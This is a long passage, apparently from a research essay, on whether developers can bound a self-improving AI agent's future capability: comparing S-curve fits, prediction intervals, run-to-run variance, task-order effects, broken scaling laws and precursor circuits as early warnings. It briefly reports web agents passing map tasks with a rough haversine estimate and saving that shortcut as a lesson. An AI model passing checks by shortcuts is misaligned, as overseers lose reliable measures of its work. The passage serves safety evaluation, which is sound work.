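| Log-sigmoid | $S_{\max}/(1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta})$ | 0.390 | shrinks by a fixed fraction per doubling |
| Log-probit | $S_{\max}\,\Phi((\ln t-\mu)/\sigma)$ | 0.398 | shrinks by a growing fraction per doubling |
| Log-Gompertz | $S_{\max}\exp(-e^{-c(\ln t-x_0)})$ | 0.402 | shrinks by a fixed fraction per doubling |
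| Weibull | $S_{\max}(1-e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\beta}})$ | 0.404 | shrinks by a fast-growing fraction per doubling |
| Log-linear | $a+b\ln t$ | 0.717 | no ceiling |

The comparison counts against the log-linear curve, whose error is almost twice as large, though that curve also has one fewer parameter. The best and worst of the four S-curves differ by 0.014 points, far too little to choose between them. But they approach their ceilings at different speeds, and the more slowly a formula approaches its ceiling, the higher that ceiling must be to fit the same slowdown in scores.

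A Weibull curve with a ceiling of 48, $\lambda$ of 4.15 hours and $\beta$ of 0.52 stays within 0.1 points of curve A at every hour from 1 to 12, but at six months it is at 48 and A is at 59. If the scores followed A and the threshold were 50, the agent would cross it after about 58 hours, while a developer who had picked the Weibull formula would claim that it never could.

ByteDance Seed are open about this. They write that the choice of formula "cannot rest on fit", and they point out that statisticians have known since the 1940s how hard it is to tell logistic and probit curves apart. They prefer the log-sigmoid because of how they think agents make progress. In their model, a task is a network of small pieces of credit, and earning some pieces makes neighbouring ones easier to reach, as a lemma does in a proof. If $y$ is the share of the attainable score that the agent has earned, progress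 is roughly proportional to $y(1-y)$, because earned pieces help and unearned pieces are what is left to gain. They also assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed, so that an agent searching at a steady rate climbs in difficulty with the logarithm of time. Together these give

$$\frac{dy}{d\ln t} = \beta\,y(1-y)$$

and the solution is the log-sigmoid.

This is a reasonable account of the first day or so, but a weak basis for a claim about month six. The main experimental support is that one continuous run beat a series of restarts, which counts against the Weibull curve as a description of repeated lucky guesses. That result gives little information about how the curve bends near the top. The derivation also assumes that the reachable part of a task stays the same. *EdgeBench* lists ways its assumptions can fail, including long chains of prerequisites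 and routes to new credit that open only much later and so move the ceiling.

### A formula that did extrapolate

The right formula can stay accurate well beyond the data it was fitted to. The best example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process adjusts its weights to make successful answers more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with eight billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). They tracked the share of correct answers on 1,000 maths problems kept out of training.

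Two formulas fitted to the first half of the same run gave different forecasts. A power law with a ceiling, fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually answer everything correctly. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours instead lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The real curve levelled off near 0.65. A log-sigmoid with an added starting score gave 0.645 from either window, and its forecast closely followed the second half of the run. For a larger model, a log-sigmoid fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000, an extrapolation ratio of 2.8.

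The two formulas become almost the same at late times, so the power law's failure must come from the early data. Below the midpoint, the log-sigmoid bends in a way the power law can't, and fitting the power law to that stretch pushes its ceiling up. Its ceiling was right only when Khatri and colleagues fitted it to late data, such as the stretch from 30,000 to 60,000 hours, by which point there is less need for a forecast.

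Any developer could check a curve by refitting it with a different starting point, which takes little effort. If dropping a few early scores lowers the fitted ceiling from 1.0 to 0.74, the ceiling is clearly unreliable. A stable ceiling is better evidence, though the check can only expose problems that show up within the run.

This success calls for some caution. Khatri and colleagues searched for the log-sigmoid's ceiling only between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have predicted 1.0, as the power law wrongly did. The value they found is well inside that range, so the limits probably didn't produce it, but the comparison was not quite even. The test was also easier than doubling the length of the run suggests. Given their fitted midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours, the curve had already covered about 93% of its rise when the forecast began. The forecasts worked for stable training recipes,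 but one popular recipe they tested became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

Training is also easier to forecast than deployment. The method and the pool of problems stayed the same throughout the study, whereas a deployed agent with frozen weights changes its own notes and tools and takes on whatever work its customers bring. The study is good evidence that a log-sigmoid can predict out to two or three times the range of the data when the process is steady, but a six-month claim based on a 72-hour run extends to about 61 times that range.

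### Why the upper bound of a ceiling is hard to find

A safety claim depends on how high the ceiling could be. An October 2026 study of a different kind of training found that this upper bound is harder to measure than the lower one. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on logic puzzles. A model had to pick the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. A puzzle's difficulty is its lookahead, the number of steps the model must search ahead to know which next step is right. Whenever the model got 98% of recent puzzles right, training moved to a greater lookahead.

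They plotted the lookahead reached against the computation used, fitted two curves to the first 70% of each model's completed stages, and used them to predict the rest. One curve was a power law with no ceiling. The other was a "saturating exponential", which is the Weibull curve from the table above with computation in place of time. In the table below, errors and ceilings are in steps of lookahead.

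| Model | Lookahead reached | Fitted ceiling | 95% interval | Forecast error, power law | Forecast error, saturating exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 46 | 51 | 49 to 57 | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75 | 82 | 78 to 83 | 16.1 | 0.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 133 | 235 | 175 to 315 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 244 | 324 | 304 to 404 | 23.9 | 17.1 |

The first two models reached about 90% of their fitted ceilings, and their intervals are narrow. Pythia-2.8B reached only 57% of its ceiling, and its interval runs from 175 to 315. Huang and colleagues computed these intervals by refitting the curve many times to resampled blocks of the data. When they used longer blocks, the lower ends hardly moved, but the upper ends for Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-0.6B rose substantially. They treat those two upper ends only as rough indications.

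A model that has reached 133 can't have a ceiling below 133, and a ceiling just above that would already have slowed it down. With a ceiling of either 300 or 500, the model would climb steadily at this stage, and the two curves would differ mainly later. Early data can therefore show that an agent will get at least this far, but an inability claim, that it will get no further, requires data covering a good part of the levelling-off.

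It isn't even clear that Pythia-2.8B has a ceiling. The two formulas fit the whole run about equally well, with errors of 2.7 and 2.2 steps, and their forecasts did not differ significantly in a formal test. All the intervals in the table are based on the assumption that the saturating exponential is correct, so they don't include the possibility that the power law is correct instead.

A formula can fit a whole run closely and still forecast poorly from part of it. For Qwen3-0.6B, the better formula had an error of 2.2 steps when fitted to the whole run, but when fitted to only the first 70% of stages, it missed the remainder by 17 steps. Errors along a single run also tend to go in the same direction because each stage builds on the one before, so many closely spaced points on a smooth curve can provide much less evidence than they appear to.

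The study also gives some reason to doubt that one formula suits all learning. The saturating exponential fit better than the power law for every model here, but the same shape came last among the four S-curves in *EdgeBench*. The two studies measure different things against different measures of time, so these results don't contradict each other. But a developer who picks a formula because it worked elsewhere would pick differently depending on which study they followed.

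### What averaging does to a curve

Psychologists had a similar, much earlier argument about the "law of practice", which describes how people's response times fall as they practise a task. Early researchers favoured a power law. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues argue that an exponential describes each individual better, and that the power law appeared only because researchers averaged over participants.

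Suppose each learner's gap to their best performance shrinks exponentially, with a half-life of 2 hours for half the group and 40 hours for the other half. The average gap shrinks by 27% in the first two hours but by only 4% between hours 12 and 14, because by then almost all of the remaining gap belongs to the slow learners. The average looks as if it is slowing down, as a power law does, even though each learner is still closing their own gap at a constant percentage rate.

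Anderson (1999) mentions an objection that most power-law fits had left out the level that response times eventually approach, and that exponentials might fit better once researchers included it. Under both laws, improvement always slows steadily. But *Refining the Law of Practice* found support for a delayed exponential, in which rapid improvement starts late, in most of the experimental set-ups it examined. The preferred formula therefore changed more than once, even though the field had decades of data on simple tasks.

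Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argues that a learning curve's shape depends mostly on the tasks and less on the learner. In the simplest version of the model, a learner masters each type of situation the first time it comes up. If there are $K$ equally common types, the chance of meeting an unfamiliar one after $n$ tasks is $(1 - 1/K)^n$, which is an exponential. If a few types are common and many are rare, with the $k$-th most common type having a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\beta)}$, that chance falls as a power law instead:

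$$x(n) \propto n^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, halving the chance of an unfamiliar situation takes four times as many tasks. If this applies even roughly to agents, a test with a small set of equally common tasks could produce a curve that flattens early, while the same agent could keep improving for months at a company whose work includes a long tail of unusual tasks.

The same power law also appears when learners with suitably varied speeds are averaged together, and when a learning system's error consists of many parts that shrink at different rates. Novikov shows that all three causes can produce the same shape with the same exponent, and concludes that nobody can work out a learner's internal structure from its curve alone. The model leaves out generalisation and transfer between skills, as Novikov acknowledges, so it is a poor guide to how fast a real agent will improve. The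 argument about inference doesn't depend on those omissions, and it implies that the log-sigmoid's close fit is not evidence for the network model that ByteDance Seed use to justify the log-sigmoid. A developer who wants to argue from a mechanism needs other evidence for that mechanism.

Averaging can also hide growth that hasn't started yet. The derivation in *EdgeBench* requires tasks to have similar midpoints and speeds, because an average of different log-sigmoids is generally not a log-sigmoid. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark have a midpoint of 1 hour and the other half a midpoint of 500 hours, all with a ceiling of 100 and an exponent of 1.5. Through hour 12, the average stays within 0.2 points of a log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 50. The average is only 52.5 at hour 72 but reaches 98 at six months.

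## How wide is the prediction interval far from the data?

Even if a developer knows the right formula for an agent's growth, the forecast for month six is uncertain, because the developer has to estimate the formula's parameters from noisy scores and because the next deployment won't repeat the test exactly. A prediction interval is a range around the forecast that accounts for both. If the scores cover only twelve hours, the interval can span most of a 100-point scale by month six, and it usually leaves out some of the largest sources of error.

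### An interval for the average and an interval for one deployment

A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the agent's average score at month six over many deployments. A prediction interval is a range for one new observation, such as the score of one customer's agent at month six. Some authors call both "confidence intervals". Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, distinguishes them because a future value is random, while a parameter is fixed.

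A safety claim needs the prediction interval. Even if the average agent stays at 45, below a danger threshold of 60, the claim fails for a customer whose agent reaches 65.

Both intervals have exact formulas for the log-linear curve, which is a straight line, $S = a + bx$, when $x = \ln t$. It can't hold forever, but it shows clearly how uncertainty grows with distance. The 95% prediction interval at a new point $x_0$ is the forecast plus or minus

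$$t^{*}\sqrt{s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{S_{xx}}\right)}$$

Here $s$ is the residual standard deviation, which is the typical distance between a score and the line, and $n$ is the number of scores. The average of their log times is $\bar{x}$, and $S_{xx} = \sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2$ measures how spread out those log times are. The multiplier $t^{*}$ comes from Student's *t* distribution and is 2.23 for twelve scores. Each term in the brackets stands for a separate source of error:

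- The 1 is the scatter of the new score around the line, which would remain even if the developer knew the line perfectly.
- The $1/n$ is uncertainty about the height of the line in the middle of the data.
- The last term is uncertainty about the slope. A small error in the slope hardly matters near the data, but its effect grows in proportion to the distance from $\bar{x}$.

The confidence interval for the average uses the same formula without the 1.

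Suppose the developer scores the agent once an hour from hour 1 to hour 12, and $s$ is 2 points. Then $\bar{x}$ is about 1.67 and $S_{xx}$ is about 6.28.

| Time | 95% half-width for the average | 95% half-width for one new score |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 12 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Hour 24 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Hour 72 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Six months | 12.0 | 12.8 |

At hour 12, most of the prediction interval's width comes from the scatter of individual scores. At six months, nearly all of it comes from uncertainty in the slope, so the prediction interval is almost the same as the confidence interval for the mean score.

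The forecast error is only 12.8 points at six months, which is 365 times as far out as the last score at hour 12. It is this small partly because $x$ is log time, which puts six months only 5.9 units beyond hour 12. The formula also assumes that the new deployment follows the same line as the test run.

### When every run has its own slope

Two copies of an agent that start out identical can learn at different speeds, because the model's outputs vary and its early notes affect what it does later. Suppose all runs have the same expected score at hour 1, but their slopes vary with a standard deviation of 2 points per unit of log time (a 2.7-fold increase in time). The variation in slopes contributes a standard deviation of 5 points at hour 12, where $x$ is 2.48, and 16.8 points at six months, where $x$ is 8.38. Even a developer who knew the average line exactly would need a 95% interval of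 about 33 points either way at six months.

Scoring one run more often does nothing to reduce this, because one run has only one slope. The standard tool for several runs is a mixed-effects model:

$$S_{ij} = (a + a_i) + (b + b_i)\,x_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$S_{ij}$ is score $j$ from run $i$. All runs share the average starting score $a$ and the average slope $b$, called fixed effects. Each run differs from these averages by $a_i$ and $b_i$, called random effects, which the model usually treats as draws from a normal distribution. The remaining scatter is $\varepsilon_{ij}$. Researchers use the same kind of model for children's heights, where every child has a different starting height and growth rate. To predict a new deployment, the developer has to allow for a new $a_i$ and $b_i$, whose values can't be known from the test runs.

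The variation in slopes is hard to estimate because each run provides only one slope, however many scores it contains. Three runs therefore provide only three observations of the quantity that matters most at month six. The table below assumes that the slopes in a set of test runs have a sample standard deviation of 2. With $K$ runs, and ignoring the hourly scatter, the half-width at six months is $t^{*} \times 2 \times 8.38 \times \sqrt{1+1/K}$, where $t^{*}$ now depends on $K$.

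| Test runs | 95% confidence interval for the true slope variation | 95% half-width for one deployment at six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 to 12.6 | 83 |
| 6 | 1.2 to 4.9 | 47 |
| 10 | 1.4 to 3.7 | 40 |
| 30 | 1.6 to 2.7 | 35 |

With three runs the interval rules out almost nothing on a 100-point scale.

A small number of runs can also make the interval far too narrow. If the true standard deviation of the slopes is 2 and the hourly scatter is as above, in about 13% of three-run experiments the slopes will look so similar that the usual estimate of their variation is zero. The analysis then treats the three runs as one larger sample and gives a half-width of about 7.5 points at six months. A developer with this result would be more confident than after a single run, but without good reason, because the true slopes do vary between runs.

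### How much repeated runs differ

Studies of self-improving web agents have typically reported just one run. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the runs to see how much the results varied. Their agents did tasks in a web browser, such as searching an online shop or managing customer records. The tasks came from the benchmarks WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910) and SCUBA (267). The underlying model was mostly GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

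Ye and colleagues tested two ways of keeping persistent memory. With Agent Workflow Memory, the model summarises successful attempts as short procedures and receives all of them on every later task. With ReasoningBank, it writes general lessons from both successes and failures, and the software retrieves the most relevant ones. They did three identical runs with each method and three with no memory. In each run, the agent went through the whole task list once.

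The benchmarks have twelve groups of tasks, so the two methods give 24 comparisons. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory than without it in 17 of them, and more than 50% higher in 11 of those. On the 180 tasks that used the coding site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. The largest gap was 10.4 points.

The 17 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it looks. Three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, and both methods are compared with the same three memory-free runs in each group. In one SCUBA group, those runs differed by only one task out of 158, so the methods appear to have increased the variation by 600% and 429%. The 10.4-point gap amounts to five tasks in a group of 48. The pattern was less clear with other models. ReasoningBank increased the variation in 7 of 12 comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B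 and in 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All three models showed large differences between runs, even where memory didn't increase them. On one group of tasks, the gap between GPT-OSS-120B's runs was 13.2 points. Ye and colleagues also tested a more flexible set-up, in which the agent edits its own files, on a benchmark of office software. On tasks involving shared documents, GPT-OSS-120B's gap was 4.7 points without memory and 14.1 points with it.

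Increasing the number of runs from three to six widened most of the gaps between the best and worst runs on WebArena. For ReasoningBank on the shopping tasks, the gap went from 3.2 points to 8.0. Adding runs can't shrink this gap, and for normally distributed results it grows by about half on average from three runs to six. This one grew to 2.5 times its original size, so the first three runs were probably unusually alike.

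The saved notes suggest how runs diverge. The map website in WebArena sometimes failed to load, and some agents instead estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally good enough to pass, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. Whether and when this happened was largely chance, but the earlier an agent saved the formula, the more often it retrieved it later.

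These results don't provide the slopes that a mixed-effects model needs, because each figure is a pass rate over a whole run. If runs diverge over time, they differ more at the end than their pass rates show.

### The order of the tasks

Even identical repeats don't capture how the order of work will vary between customers. Benchmarks usually have a fixed order, and their designers tend to write the easy tasks first. In two of the three default sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, an agent without memory passed around 75% of the earliest tasks but less than 40% of those after the first 150.

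On WebArena, the agent passed 54.8% of the tasks without memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank in the default order, a gain of 1.5 points that could easily be noise ($p = 0.23$). With ReasoningBank in two random orders, it passed 49.8% and 50.7%, an average of about 4.5 points below the result without memory. Changing only the order therefore lowered the pass rate by about six points, four times the apparent gain from memory.

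The effect depends on the tasks. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank kept a small gain in both random orders. But on WebArena, a developer who tested only the default order would expect memory to help slightly, and that forecast would be wrong for customers whose tasks arrive in random order.

Ye and colleagues traced part of the loss to bad lessons. The model that wrote the notes lacked the information that the agent could only use a browser, and it kept recommending programming interfaces the agent couldn't reach. Giving this model the scoring rules, the website's error messages and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the loss. The agent still did worse than one with no memory, and the rest of the loss remains unexplained.

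The recommended practice of testing with several runs and random task orders also makes the prediction interval reflect more of the actual uncertainty. When the developer shuffles the tasks for each run, the effect of order shows up as variation between runs, which a mixed-effects model can estimate. The interval can't include that effect if every run uses the same order. The same is true of the mix of tasks. If all the runs consist of software work, they provide no data for estimating how differently the agent would develop at a law firm.

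### Why 95% intervals miss more than 5% of the time

*Statistical Intervals* (Meeker, Hahn and Escobar, 2017) describes the purpose of statistical intervals in its overview as quantifying sampling uncertainty. Sampling uncertainty is the error that comes from having one limited sample when another could have given a different result. It doesn't include the possibility that the formula is wrong or that the process will change.

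In practice this makes prediction intervals too narrow. According to R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, intervals from one common family of forecasting models that were meant to contain 95% of later observations contained only 71% to 87%. Chatfield describes a similar problem with neural networks fitted to a well-known series of airline data. Their typical error was about twice as large on new data as on the data used for fitting, and the ratio was even higher for more complicated networks, although they fitted the original data better.

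One reason is that analysts try several formulas, keep the best and then calculate the interval as if they had known from the start that it was correct. Chatfield calls this illogical. A developer who compares five growth curves and reports an interval for the best one does the same. The uncertainty this leaves out can be larger than the interval itself. The two log-sigmoids that stayed within 1.2 points of each other for twelve hours were 30 points apart at six months, and the 12.8-point half-width calculated above does not account for that difference.

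Even the right formula gives too narrow an interval when errors are positively correlated. If the developer in the example had scored the agent every five minutes instead of every hour, there would be 133 scores instead of 12, and the half-width at six months would fall from 12.8 points to 5.4. But the formula is valid only if the errors are independent, and a network fault or a bad note that lowers one score will probably lower the next one too.

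Neighbouring errors can be strongly correlated. In the logic-puzzle study by Huang and colleagues, the correlation was above 0.8. Under a simple model of errors with a correlation of 0.8, 244 points estimate an average about as precisely as 27 independent ones. Huang and colleagues avoided some of this problem by comparing their formulas on the number of training steps that each stage took, since errors in those counts were roughly independent. A developer could similarly model the gain in each hour instead of the total score.

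A safety claim also covers more than one moment and usually more than one customer. Chatfield points out that if a forecaster makes a separate 95% interval for each month of a year, the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is well above 5%. Similarly, with 1,000 independent customer deployments and a perfectly accurate 95% interval, about 25 agents would still exceed the upper limit. Given the slope variation from before, a developer would need a margin of about 28 points above the average to be 95% confident that one agent stays below the limit at month six, and about 65 points to be 95% confident that all 1,000 do.

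### What the remedies have to assume

The bootstrap, which Huang and colleagues used for their ceilings, refits a curve to hundreds of data sets resampled from the original scores or from the errors around the fitted curve. The spread of the refitted forecasts gives the interval. This works for complicated curves but still assumes the formula is correct. Chatfield cites a study by Meade and Islam that compared three ways of calculating prediction intervals for growth curves and found the bootstrap intervals "far too narrow".

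Huang and colleagues resampled in blocks, which preserves some of the correlation between errors. Their blocks were about six stages long for the longest run, but the correlation lasted longer than that, so they call the resulting intervals for the size of the fitting error descriptive rather than properly calibrated. To capture differences between deployments, a developer would have to resample entire runs. Three runs give only ten distinct combinations, and none contains a run steeper than the steepest one observed.

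Another approach is to average over several formulas. In a study by Draper that Chatfield recounts, ten economic models used data up to 1980 to predict the price of oil in 1990. Their forecasts often differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. When Draper combined the models, only about 20% of the total predictive variance came from uncertainty about the future within a chosen model. By that estimate, an interval that accounted for disagreement between models would be more than twice as wide as a typical single-model interval.

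Averaging requires weights, and early data may do little to help choose them. In Bayesian model averaging, each formula starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls depending on how well the formula explains the data. If two curves fit the first twelve hours equally well, their relative probabilities don't change. Suppose a developer gives a prior probability of 90% to the log-sigmoid that reaches 59 at six months and 10% to the one that reaches 89. If noise hides the small difference between them during the run, the developer will still put the chance of crossing a threshold of 70 at about 10% afterward, based entirely on the prior. The average also gives no weight to formulas that nobody included.

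Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, used a much larger set of candidate curves. They generated 1.6 million artificial curves from several formulas, hid the later part of each, and trained a neural network to predict the hidden part as a probability distribution. Given the first few points of a real curve, the trained network could produce a forecast with an interval in a single step. They tested it on curves that plot a model's error against quantities such as the amount of training data.

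The network's typical error on 72 image-classification curves was about 2.8%, compared with 4.1% for the best single formula. Its probabilities also matched the later points better than those from conventional Bayesian fits of single formulas. The advantage was largest on curves where the error falls, rises and then falls again. The network did worse than a conventional fit on some simple translation curves, possibly because its training included complications that those curves lacked.

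But the forecasts depend on what the artificial curves contained. Many had breaks, where the trend changes. For curves that only fell, Lee and colleagues always placed the breaks before the cut-off, because allowing later ones led to very wide intervals and poorer forecasts. The network therefore never had to predict a new break in a steadily falling curve. As a result, it forecasts that steady progress will continue. In one of their examples, the error had only fallen before the cut-off, and the forecast missed the rise that followed.

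That choice makes sense for someone deciding whether to pay for more training data, but it is poorly suited to a safety claim, which has to allow for a sudden speed-up. A developer could train a similar network on curves with later breaks, but the width of the interval would then depend heavily on how often the developer chose to include such curves.

Other methods use the record of past forecast errors instead of choosing a probability model. In 1988 Gardner measured a forecasting method's errors separately for each distance ahead, then applied Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity with a known mean and variance can fall far from its mean. For 95% coverage, this means allowing about 4.5 standard deviations either way instead of the usual 2. On 111 real series, the intervals contained 95.8% of later observations. But for an agent at month six, the method needs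 errors from forecasts made six months ahead, which a twelve-hour run can't supply.

Conformal prediction has the same limitation. The method takes a set of completed cases, records how far each result exceeded its forecast, and uses one of the largest errors as the margin for the next case. Its guarantee holds for any forecasting formula, even a bad one, if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. If 20 deployments are exchangeable, the chance that the twentieth exceeds its forecast by more than any of the other 19 did is at most 1 in 20. A 95% upper limit for month six therefore requires at least 19 completed six-month deployments with the same model, the same software and a comparable mix of customers. Nineteen twelve-hour runs would give a valid limit for hour 12, but not for month six.

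## Can a break in the curve be seen before it happens?

Every prediction interval calculated so far assumes that an agent's growth continues the trend in the test data. A break is a point where the trend changes slope, so extrapolating from earlier data gives misleading predictions. Opus 5.5's jump in NetHack was one example. Most research on breaks plots a model's error against the amount of data or computation used to train it. This research suggests that a sharp break barely affects the scores until the data have nearly reached it.

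### A formula with breaks in it

A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several such lines with bends:

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\,B_1 B_2 \cdots B_n, \qquad B_i = \frac{1}{\bigl[1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\bigr]^{f_i c_i}}$$

Here $y$ is usually an error rate, so lower is better, and $x$ is the quantity that researchers increase, such as the number of training examples. The constants have these meanings:

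- $a$ is the limit that the error approaches as $x$ grows.
- $b$ sets the height of the curve.
- $c_0$ is the steepness of the first line.
- $n$ is the number of breaks.
- $d_i$ is the value of $x$ where break $i$ occurs.
- $c_i$ is the change in steepness at that break. If it is negative enough, the error starts to rise.
- $f_i$ sets how gradual the break is, with small values giving a sharp corner.

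Each break contributes one factor, $B_i$. This factor is close to 1 when $x$ is far below $d_i$ and close to $(x/d_i)^{-c_i}$ when $x$ is far above it, so the break adds $c_i$ to the steepness of the curve beyond $d_i$. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law with a limit.

The amount of warning depends mostly on $f_i$. For a single break with $c_1 = 2$, the table shows the percentage by which the break has lowered the curve below the old line, with both measured from the limit $a$.

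| Position of $x$ | Sharp break ($f_1 = 0.1$) | Gradual break ($f_1 = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of $d_1$ | 0.00% | 17% |
| 50% of $d_1$ | 0.02% | 56% |
| 90% of $d_1$ | 6% | 72% |
| At $d_1$ | 13% | 75% |
| Twice $d_1$ | 75% | 89% |

The gradual break bends the curve early enough for a careful fit to detect it. Halfway to the sharp break, the curve differs by only 0.02% from one with no break. If results vary by 2% from run to run, averaging 10,000 runs would only reduce the noise to 0.02%, which is as large as the difference itself.

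Caballero and colleagues fitted their broken law and four older formulas to the early part of many training curves, then compared the forecasts with the rest of each curve. Three of the older formulas were versions of the power law and one was S-shaped. The broken law gave the best forecast on 69.44% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. The runners-up were best on 13.89% and 10%, respectively.

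Those percentages show how often each formula won, but not by how much. When Lee and colleagues tested the same formulas on the same image tasks, the typical error was 4.06% for the broken law and 4.15% for the S-shaped formula. On 192 curves from the training of language models, the broken law was the worst of the five, with an error of about 10%, compared with 4% for the S-shaped formula. It did much better on 16 curves where the error falls, rises and falls again, with roughly half the error of the next-best formula. The broken law's extra constants seem to reduce error on curves that bend but increase it on others.

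With enough segments, the broken law can fit any smooth curve, so only accurate forecasts are evidence for it, not a close fit. In nearly all of Caballero and colleagues' tests, the fitted points already included the region around a break. The tests therefore show that the law can continue a curve after a break has become visible. In one case it did this to scales more than 100,000 times larger than the fitted data, so distance alone evidently doesn't make extrapolation fail.

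### The four-digit addition experiment

Caballero and colleagues tested how much of a break has to be visible by training small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add four-digit numbers. They used training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples and, at each size, averaged the results of more than 1,000 networks trained from different random starting points.

The error follows one power law up to about 415 training examples and a much steeper one after that. The formula predicted the steep part accurately only when the fitted data included training sets of at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the size at which the break occurs, and by then the steep fall was well under way.

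To check whether noise was hiding the break, the researchers calculated exact points from the fitted curve and tried to recover the curve from those points alone. This is equivalent to averaging infinitely many training runs. The fit also started from the correct formula, which no real forecaster would have. It still needed points up to about 415, almost exactly where the break was.

The formula leaves some trace of a break at every earlier point, but for a very sharp break, the trace is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to register, since it keeps only about 16 digits. With $f_1 = 0.01$, the trace is less than one part in $10^{30}$ halfway to the break.

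Caballero and colleagues drew three conclusions:

1. If a curve has a sharp enough break, the data must reach a certain point before anyone can extrapolate it perfectly, no matter how many training runs they average.
2. If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the data, no current method can predict the curve after that break.
3. If a sharp break lies far enough back within the data, the points before it often do nothing to improve the forecast.

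A safety claim must allow for another break beyond the data, because the fitting procedure can't rule one out. Caballero and colleagues suggest holding back the last few data points and choosing the number of breaks that best predicts them. This can find breaks already in the data, but it can't detect a later sharp break, because such a break has no effect on the points held back.

A break during a test run also makes the run less useful for extrapolation than its length suggests. Suppose an agent's trend breaks sharply at hour 60 of a 72-hour run. If the earlier scores no longer help predict later ones, the developer has only 12 hours of data on the current trend, and the extrapolation ratio for six months rises from 61 to 365.

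Flat scores also don't rule out a coming break. Lee and colleagues point out that a curve can be flat because it has nearly reached its limit or because its steep part hasn't started. An agent whose score stays at 5% through three days of hacking exercises could be in either situation.

### Looking for earlier signs

Later work has mostly confirmed the limit. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to several quantities at once, such as model size and the number of training steps. In one test, a network had to work out which four of 40 bits determine the answer to a puzzle. The formula extrapolated the results accurately, even though the network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. In a noiseless simulation, however, accurate forecasts again required fitting the formula to points close enough to each break.

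The training step at which a break occurs can depend on the size of the model, so researchers may be able to observe the break in models where it comes early and use those results to predict it in models where it comes later. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) takes a similar approach. Further training on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and adding more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones. Researchers can use that shift to estimate when the ability will appear without the extra training. A comparable test for agents might use better tools or a stronger model to try to make the break happen early enough to observe during the test run.

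Looking inside the model might also help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, notes that internal changes need not happen at the same time as changes in behaviour. An internal change that reliably came before a change in behaviour could serve as a warning.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the most careful test of this idea. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random starting points. Between training steps 5,650 and 7,400, all of them suddenly learned to copy sequences from earlier in the text. That ability depends on a simpler circuit, which forms first and keeps track of the previous token.

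When this circuit formed predicted the order in which the networks learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the run. The ordinary training error predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already happening. Early improvement in copying did not predict when the change would happen.

Howe then kept the forecasting rule unchanged and applied it to new networks. The predicted intervals contained the actual time of the change for all ten wider networks and for nine of ten networks trained on a different language. Halving the learning rate or the batch size, two settings of the training process, more than doubled the gap between warning and change, so assuming a fixed gap of 975 steps would have failed in those cases. A proportional rule worked better. The circuit formed about 84% of the way to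 the change, and forecasts based on that proportion were right for all five networks in a further blind test.

False alarms were harder to avoid. Howe also trained networks that could never learn to copy, for example because their text contained no repetition. In the original language, none set off the alarm. But in a language where tracking the previous token was useful for other reasons, all ten networks did. Also requiring an early sign in the network's behaviour eliminated these false alarms, at least in the two kinds of language tested.

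This is good evidence that some breaks in training can be detected in advance, but the ability was simple, the networks were small, and researchers already knew which circuit to watch. Howe acknowledges that most concerning capabilities have no known precursor, and that a developer with a single large training run has no comparison runs in which the capability cannot form.

The warning also comes only shortly before the change. If the precursor forms at 84% of the time to the change, the change comes about 1.19 times as far into the run as the alarm, with Howe's interval running from 1.11 to 1.36. If the same proportions held for agents, which nobody has shown, a 72-hour run without an alarm would rule out a break only until about hour 80, using the lower end of that interval.

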